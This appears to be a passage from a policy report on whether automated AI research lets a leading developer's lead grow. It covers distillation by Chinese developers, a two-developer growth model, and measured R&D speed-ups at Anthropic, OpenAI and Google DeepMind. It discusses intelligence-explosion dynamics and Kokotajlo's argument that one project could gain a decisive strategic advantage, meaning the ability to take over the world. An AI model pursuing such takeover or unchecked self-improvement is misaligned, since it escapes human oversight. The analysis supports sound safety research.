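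On the evidence so far, distillation probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of time and computing power, but they could build strong models without it. Leaders could pull ahead by withholding their best models if the American agencies are right, and Whitfill's follower could not keep up. But if the Zyphra researcher is right, followers have a more secure way to keep up, because they can do most of the necessary training themselves.

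Even a temporary delay may stop a follower from catching up. A follower that needs six months to replace its distilled data falls at most six months behind if the leader's research continues at the same speed. But if the leader is using a private model to work much faster, the follower also needs a way to speed up its own research.

### Followers automate research too

Chinese developers have already started to automate their research, partly with American models. Anthropic found that Alibaba used Claude to help develop the internal systems it builds models on, create practice problems for reinforcement learning and study new model designs. SenseTime used Claude to start and monitor training runs. These companies are doing roughly what Whitfill described, using the leader's current model to build their next ones. If the leader withheld its best research model, they would lose this help but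 could still use whatever models it sold.

They also have models of their own. In February 2026 MiniMax announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and it later claimed that its M2.7 model was the first to assist in its own training. *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes a system at the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute that collects records of AI agents using tools and feeds them back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. These numbers are hard to interpret, since a company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research nearly as much, and a new design is useful only if it still works in large models.

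A follower can build an automated researcher by starting with the best open-weight model and training it further for research. The four-month gap Epoch AI measured between open and closed models would then be a rough guide to how far behind the follower's research tools are, although general ability and research ability may not improve at the same rate.

American developers mostly expect AI to improve itself by writing code and running experiments on computers, but Qian found that many leading Chinese scientists and executives instead imagine a system that learns by acting in the physical world. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, spoke of building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and using the results of its actions to improve it. Wu Yongming, who runs Alibaba, argued that AI cannot keep improving from existing data alone, because that data is limited to what people have already expressed.

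This kind of self-improvement would be slower, since robots have to gather experience in real time. Qian suspects that the idea appeals in China because it relies less on chips, which are scarce there, and more on factories and robots, which are plentiful. She warns against inferring that Chinese developers are neglecting the American approach. Automating code and research is useful to a company whatever it believes about the route to human-level AI, and it can do so without announcing any grand ambition.

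By the second half of 2026, Chinese researchers were discussing the software version more openly. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) covers *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September report by researchers from leading universities and technology companies on how AI could come to refine its own abilities. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called self-improvement a critical path to human-level AI and warned that it could make human oversight harder. The Chinese technology site Leiphone was more sober, reporting in *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统* that no Chinese developer yet dared to let AI change a model's weights by itself, but that all of them were using AI to rework the systems that produce models.

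Automating research doesn't remove the shortage of chips, however, and Epoch AI thinks it could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of computing power between leaders and followers stayed the same. Some Chinese commentators worry about this too. *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a December commentary in TMTPost, argues that limited computing power and shrinking opportunities for distillation are holding Chinese developers back, and that China needs a self-sufficient research cycle now that AI can help improve AI.

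### What guarding the weights leaves open

If followers have this many ways to learn from a leader, protecting the model file blocks only one of them. Thieves can also steal other useful information. Toner reminded the senators that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. A former Google employee, Linwei Ding, was found guilty in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

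Followers can catch up without stealing the leader's weights, and they do so sooner by buying access to its models, distilling them, copying its ideas and doing their own research. Delaying a theft past the point when they would have caught up anyway gains the leader nothing. To benefit from a longer delay, the leader would have to slow its followers by withholding its models and keeping its methods secret, and accept the loss of revenue.

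The argument that followers keep up is strongest for models the public can use. As of September, Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which were not publicly available.

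## When a head start grows: a model of two developers

A follower that cannot use the leader's best model can still automate its own research with the models it has. Both developers then go through the same kind of process, with the follower some months behind. A simple mathematical model, built for this report, can help work out whether the gap widens. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and its growth law comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

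### The growth law

Suppose AI systems do all of a developer's research and its stock of chips stays fixed. Let A be the level of its software, measured by the number of automated researchers the chips can run relative to the starting number, so that A starts at 1. When better software doubles A, the developer's research staff doubles too.

The starting number of AI researchers could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research work. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

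As A rises, the larger staff makes faster progress, but the remaining ideas are harder to find. The returns to research effort, r, compare these two forces. They cancel out if r is 1. Research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The growth law is:

growth rate of A = k × A^(b(r − 1))

The growth rate is the proportion by which A rises per month. It equals k at the start, when A is 1, and k is higher for a developer that has more chips or uses them better. The positive number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and it also determines how strongly the growth rate changes when r differs from 1. For example, if b is 1 and r is 1.4, every doubling of A raises the growth rate by about a third, so the next doubling takes about three quarters as long.

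Chan and colleagues reach the same law by assuming that the growth rate is proportional to the research staff raised to the power λ, divided by A^β because progress gets harder as A rises. The staff is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). In their model, r is λ/β and b is β.

Keeping the chips fixed is a strong assumption. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* attributes half of recent AI progress to increased computing power. A developer that stopped adding chips would lose that half, so its software research would have to go twice as fast to maintain the old pace.

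### An identical follower

A follower has the same k, b and r as the leader but starts six months later. It goes through the same levels at the same speeds, so its calendar lag is always six months, whatever the value of r.

The leader's capability lead equals the progress it has made in the past six months. If r is above 1, the leader makes more progress in each six-month period than in the one before, so its capability lead grows. The lead stays constant if r is 1 and shrinks if r is below 1. The table shows how many times higher the leader's A is than the follower's. It assumes that b is 1 and that A initially doubles every six months, which is Forethought's estimate of how quickly AI software has been getting more efficient.

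| Months since the leader started | r = 0.6 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |

With r at 1.4, the formula makes A infinite before the 22nd month, so something must stop the process earlier. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits. An identical follower would then catch up, reaching the same limit six months after the leader. A growing capability lead over such a follower is therefore temporary, but six months may be long enough for the leader to do something the follower cannot undo.

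### A slower follower

If the follower has half the leader's k, perhaps because it has fewer chips, it takes twice as long to get from any level to the next. Suppose the leader starts in month 0 and reaches a certain level in month 12. The follower starts in month 6 and needs 24 months, so it reaches that level in month 30. The calendar lead has grown from six months to eighteen, and each further month of the leader's progress adds another month to it.

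This result doesn't depend on r, so a follower with half the k falls further behind in calendar time even if research is slowing down. In this model, unequal speed lengthens a calendar lead, but self-improvement alone does not.

The size of the capability lead depends on r. With r at 1, the lead grows without limit. With r at 0.6, it levels off near 5.7 times, so a slower follower can't close the gap despite diminishing returns. With r at 1.4, the capability lead becomes enormous, but the leader approaches its limit so soon that the calendar lead can't exceed about 28 months.

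By the same arithmetic, a follower with a tenth of the leader's k would reach the leader's one-year level nine and a half years after the leader did. Real developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power have trailed by months. Research speed may not be proportional to computing power, but the more obvious explanation is that the leaders' discoveries reach other developers, which the model has so far assumed doesn't happen.

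### Adding spillovers and better chips

Suppose r is 1, the leader's A doubles every six months, and the follower's own research would double its A every twelve. Spillovers now add to the follower's growth, and they add more the further behind it is, because it has more to learn. If the gap is measured in doublings of A and spillovers remove a quarter of it each month, it settles at a third of a doubling, or two months of the leader's progress.

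Now let automation make both developers' research ten times as fast. The result depends on whether spillovers speed up too:

| | Capability lead | Calendar lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 1.3 times | 2 months |
| Research ten times as fast, spillovers unchanged | 10 times | 2 months |
| Research and spillovers both ten times as fast | 1.3 times | 6 days |

Some spillovers would probably speed up. Followers could distil the leader's models more often if it released them more often, and could use their own AI systems to help reproduce published methods. But hiring a rival's researchers would take about as long as it does now.

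Better chips also shorten a calendar lead when both developers can buy them. If new chips double k for both developers once both have started, the identical follower needs three months for the amount of research that took the leader six, so the calendar lead falls to three months. The leader reaches any given level of software sooner, but its capability lead at that level is the same as it would have been with the old chips.

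### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, made an influential argument about growing leads in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019). He argued that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to take over the world, even if AI developed gradually across many companies and countries. Many people had thought this impossible because rivals would always be close behind.

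Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought a great power with a thirty-year lead over everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered them. At the higher speed, a lead of four months to three years should be enough. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project would get into such a position.

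To show how the lead might arise, Kokotajlo imagined projects that can publish their discoveries or hoard them. Each project builds on its own hoard and on everything public. The project with the largest hoard makes discoveries slightly faster, so its hoard grows faster than the others, even if it doesn't out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo also expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb.

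He later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that this argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If every project hoards everything, they are like identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds, as it did for the identical follower.

In reality, projects share many of their ideas. Kokotajlo supposed that a leader makes 10 percent of its discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public work. Public work then acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them still increases a little, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

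In an invented example, a leader is 12 ideas ahead of a follower and each project gains two ideas a month, so the lead is six months. The pace then rises to about 20 ideas a month. Both projects gain the same 18 public ideas, and the leader finds 2 of its own while the follower finds 1.5. After a year the leader is 18 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains that many in four weeks.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout such a speed-up would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. But he still thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when the speed-up began could probably gain a decisive advantage. He answered "Maybe" when a reader suggested that such an advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time.

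His correction is strongest when most progress is public. If a leader's private models do nearly all of its research, public progress helps the leader and its followers equally little. The lag would then return to a constant six months if the followers are as fast as the leader, or grow if they are slower.

### Estimates of r

Most recent claims about r in AI research go back to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Whitfill is the economist who imagined a follower using GPT-8 to build GPT-9. He and Ho compared how quickly software efficiency and the number of published papers had each grown in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of papers as a proxy for research effort.

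The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models goes from 1.1 to 3.2, while the intervals for the other two fields reach down to 0.7 and 0.4. In those two fields, it is therefore uncertain whether the capability gap between a leader and an identical follower would grow or shrink.

Chan and colleagues turned these estimates into a projection. Averaging across the three fields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31 percent. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on an estimate of the recent pace. After about 17 months, research would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. An identical follower six months behind would begin with software about 2.6 times worse than the leader's. By month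 17, its software would be about 35 times worse by the same formula.

The projection assumes that r stays at this level and that nothing else slows progress. The average λ is also suspiciously high. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their rate of progress, but economists usually cap it at 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. With a λ of 1 and the same r, reaching ten times the initial pace would take about 23 months.

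Other biases could push r either way. Chan and colleagues point out that software improved while computing power was growing rapidly. If more chips made some of the software gains possible, as with the Transformer, r on fixed chips would be lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that they did not count papers from other fields, although language models borrow ideas from those fields. Counting more academic research might raise r, because academia has probably grown more slowly than AI companies.

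Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that uses OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025 instead of counting papers. Their figures imply a return to research, r, of about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a similar answer from newer data. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year, which makes r about 1.

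Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself before full automation. With a return of 1, this would require each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to make research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

### If experiments need more chips

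These values of r don't settle what happens when the supply of chips is fixed, because automated researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill make a simple adjustment for this. They estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input and researchers for a third, so if only the number of researchers can grow, r should be cut to a third of its estimated value. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then becomes 0.4 to 0.6, and an identical follower's capability gap shrinks instead of growing. Chan and colleagues don't include this adjustment in their projection.

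The adjustment assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments to a moderate degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far it can in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Clever researchers might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones. But if some ideas have to be tested in very large models, even an unlimited number of researchers would have to wait for chips.

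Whitfill and Wu looked at what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can easily replace researchers' work with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee. The strength of this response is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1 and the returns to research are high enough, automated researchers can compensate for scarce chips well enough for software progress to accelerate. If it is below 1, progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers alone could have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

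Their two versions of the calculation give very different results. The first counts raw computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers and chips replace each other easily. The second counts how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. These experiments took more computing power as the models grew, and this version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

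We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and they assumed that research always used a third as much computing power as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for 2024, that OpenAI used 90 percent of its development computing for experiments and other work outside final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not distort the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

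Even a shortage of experiments might not limit progress until late in the speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Forethought's Tom Davidson, gives an example where researchers and chips are complements, with an elasticity of substitution a little above 0.8. Unlimited superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress to at most about 30 times today's pace. At that speed, a six-month lead would still equal fifteen years of progress at today's pace.

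In the two-developer model, a strict shortage of experiments has the same effect as an r of zero. The capability gap between the leader and an otherwise identical follower shrinks. But a follower with half the k still falls further behind in calendar time, and its software settles at half the leader's level. So this objection counts against the claim that self-improvement makes leads grow, but a developer with few chips would still fall further behind.

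### Time that extra researchers cannot save

A larger research staff cannot skip the months it takes to train a new model. Forethought thinks more efficient training could shorten each run, but it is unclear by how much.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on this delay. He defines the generation time as the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, from one improvement to the next. Growth laws like the one above treat improvement as continuous, which is why A can become infinite in a finite time. Ord proves that this cannot happen if the generation time has a minimum, however much each generation improves on the last, although progress can still accelerate dramatically for a while.

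The number of generations between two developers matters more than whether A could ever become infinite. Suppose each generation is twice as good as the last. If a generation takes six months, an identical follower six months behind is one generation behind, a factor of two. If automation cuts the generation time to one month, the same six-month lag is six generations, a factor of 64.

Ord thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, automation shortens the generation time and growth accelerates. Once the generation time cannot fall any further, growth continues at a high but constant rate, and it finally levels off as the software nears a ceiling. The capability gap between the leader and an identical follower would widen in the first phase, hold steady in the second and close in the last. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between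 a leading system and a rival a few months behind. He also shows that we cannot tell from returns measured over a limited period whether growth will eventually explode, so even with a good estimate of r today, we would not know how the gap ends up.

Research also takes longer because its tasks depend on each other. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity would not double in ten minutes however many engineers joined it. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, usually several times over. A million automated researchers would also need ways to divide the work, avoid duplication and combine their results. Trammell calls these parallelization technology and mentions Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example.

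If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as the research workforce grows, an r above 1 still leads to an explosion. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If it improves only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely, even with a high r. The capability gap between the leader and an identical follower would then rise to a new level and stay there.

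Such a limit would help followers with few chips. If nobody can coordinate more than two million researchers, a leader able to run 20 million gains little from the other 18 million, and a follower with a tenth of the chips can still run two million. Trammell expects automated researchers to be easier to coordinate than people, but says hardly anyone has studied how high the limit is.

Limits on software research also matter less if automation spreads to the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between fields of research with the money a growing economy can put back into research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if task automation advances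 quickly enough.

This result makes an explosion more likely, but not a lasting lead. Much of the extra growth would come from chips, equipment and investment, which a developer cannot keep to itself as it can a training method. If followers could buy the same chips, the calendar lead would shorten. If export controls kept the chips from them, k would rise only for the leader.

### What the leader would be ahead in

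In all these calculations, A measures efficiency or the number of automated researchers, not their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. A few researchers with better judgement might achieve more than many more mediocre ones, so a given lead in A could be worth more or less than it appears.

Whether a capability gap is growing can also depend on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, the Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line, while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially, and both describe the same progress. A leader could keep a constant lead in Elo points while its lead in another measure of strength kept growing. A lead measured in time doesn't have this problem, because a follower that reaches the leader's level six months later is six months behind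 on either scale.

A leader may also pull ahead only in the skills that improve AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow capabilities from the broad ones that raise economic output. Automated researchers can quickly check whether a change makes training cheaper, but many other skills need slow feedback from the real world. Progress may also come in spurts. If AI speeds up only one of two necessary parts of training, the other soon accounts for most of the cost. Similarly, code that already uses chips at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. The leader would gain a lot at first and then stall, and a follower making the same improvements a few months later would close the gap.

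## How much AI has sped up AI research

AI systems do all of the research in the two-developer model but only part of it at real companies. The argument for delay holds only if that part is making models improve noticeably faster.

AI companies published many figures in 2026 on how much AI has sped up AI research, but they measure different things. Some give the share of the work that AI does, some give the productivity of the staff, and a few give how fast the models improve. AI's share of the work can rise a lot while the models improve only slightly faster. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of the week writing code and the rest choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If AI took over all the coding, it would write 100 percent of the code, but the researcher would get through only 25 percent more work. If there were no more chips to run the extra experiments,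 the models might hardly improve any faster.

### The share of work that AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude was writing over 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75 percent of Google DeepMind's production code, and the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September.

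Anthropic tried to cover research work other than coding as well in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. It used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least collaborated on over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

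To get these numbers, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so Claude was grading its own contribution. The rise since February may also look larger than it was, because many tasks could have been just below the line between collaborating and leading, and a modest improvement would have pushed them all over it.

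OpenAI instead estimates how often AI agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. Its latest figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the shares that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
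|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The average combines widely varying success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

These success rates cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate, so they don't measure the share of all research that agents could do. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may delegate better-suited tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

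An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents completed successfully in the summer needed at least one human intervention. Little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Researchers still use the agents heavily. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and by October that figure was $2,400. The heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Spending on this scale suggests that researchers find the agents useful, though presumably they aren't spending their own money.

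### How much more the staff get done

Anthropic has said that its engineers produce eight times as much code as before, but The Decoder notes that the company thinks this overstates their productivity gain. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. It also makes coding so easy that people take on minor projects they would otherwise have skipped. When Anthropic asked its staff how much more productive AI made them, the median answer was four times.

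Such surveys are not very reliable. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier staff survey by Anthropic and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

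OpenAI has some evidence that doesn't depend on people's impressions. Among researchers who run experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot, which would allow more experiments with or without agents. Researchers also ask each other for technical help less often. Several teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance has fallen so far that one team stopped holding them.

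Even a reliable estimate of productivity would not tell us how much faster the models are improving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress to the productivity it would require. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, and her calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
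2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the supply of chips doesn't change, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much work, because nine is three squared. Cotra's range becomes four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. After several months at the higher pace, the required increase might be about ten times.

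A tenfold speed-up means that everyone does everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast. This differs from having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra notes that Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from the company's internal models. This fits her estimate well, but it too relies on people judging their own speed.

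Other estimates of the productivity increase needed to double progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold increase would be enough. Anthropic said it would take roughly ten times the increase it was observing, or about 40 times if the observed increase was fourfold. The Redwood paper is very sceptical of that figure.

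The estimated speedup depends heavily on how one converts productivity gains into faster progress. If Anthropic's employees were four times as productive, Redwood's estimate would imply that the pace of progress had nearly doubled. The first two steps of Cotra's calculation would give a speedup of about 1.5 times, since four times the work makes methods improve twice as fast and methods account for half of progress. Anthropic's estimate would imply well short of a doubling. Measuring the pace of progress directly is therefore better, if possible.

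### How much faster the models improve

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95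 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

If the calculation includes models from all developers, the speed-up falls to 1.4 times. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other developers do.

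Data on public models show less sign of acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. Discovering a new training method can therefore speed up progress considerably, whether or not AI helps with the research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when it introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. Outsiders see less acceleration than the company does, possibly partly because its best models are still private.

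METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, though other factors probably contributed to the increase in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. But AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

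The public can't check much of METR's reasoning and has to trust its judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since details of how a leader speeds up its research could help followers do the same.

METR was fairly but not completely independent of Anthropic. It took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and noted that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and other research.

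Anthropic had given a slightly lower estimate in August, describing the speed-up from AI in its public report as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

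The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy makes a doubling of progress a formal threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed this early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

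A company may prefer to report a number just below such a threshold. It may also want to impress investors with how useful its models are, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It is unclear whether these incentives would push its estimates up or down overall.

### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

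One explanation is that people were still doing much of the work. About 88 percent of code changes needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute to the change. Another is that AI helped a great deal but only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, in which case progress would have slowed without it. We cannot tell from a steady index whether AI contributed nothing or was needed to maintain the pace.

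In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International links this to a faster release schedule, as Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But a company can release models more often without improving them any faster. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, so more computing power could explain some of the recent gains. Kavukcuoglu may be right that AI now contributes a lot, but he gave no estimate of the pace, so his remark is weaker evidence than the October measurements.

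### What longer tasks can tell us

METR also tests public models, which lets it compare developers without access to their internal data. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the time horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

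At this rate the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, but that doesn't make research ten times as fast. The time horizon measures which tasks a model can do, not how much time it saves. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours, someone still has to check which ones it got right. A program can sometimes do this in seconds, but a researcher may need a day to read the code or repeat an experiment.

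It also isn't clear how well the result carries over to work without checkable answers. Developers have made models good at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Choosing a research direction is harder to train this way because it can take months to find out whether the choice was good.

METR therefore included some tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI abilities, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

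The time horizon is still good evidence that AI will be able to take over larger pieces of research engineering. If AI's judgement improves more slowly, researchers will spend more of their time choosing and interpreting experiments, and that work will increasingly determine how fast research goes. OpenAI expects something similar, and warns that its overall progress probably won't speed up as much as its figures for code and experiments suggest.

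### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

A developer could double its pace of progress once and then stay at that pace, without accelerating further. Cotra explains that even maintaining the doubled pace would require AI to help more and more, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before.

According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures from July, each index point raised research productivity by 9 percent, still short of the 15 percent needed for the feedback to sustain itself. These gains compound, so over 14 points, or about a year of progress at the public rate, 9 percent per point multiplies research productivity by a little over three, while 15 percent multiplies it by seven.

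Their estimate is older than METR's assessment of Anthropic, which persuaded some researchers that the feedback is stronger than they had thought. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought breaks the feedback into three links: better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the first link, because a moderate improvement in the models was followed by a large increase in the work they could do.

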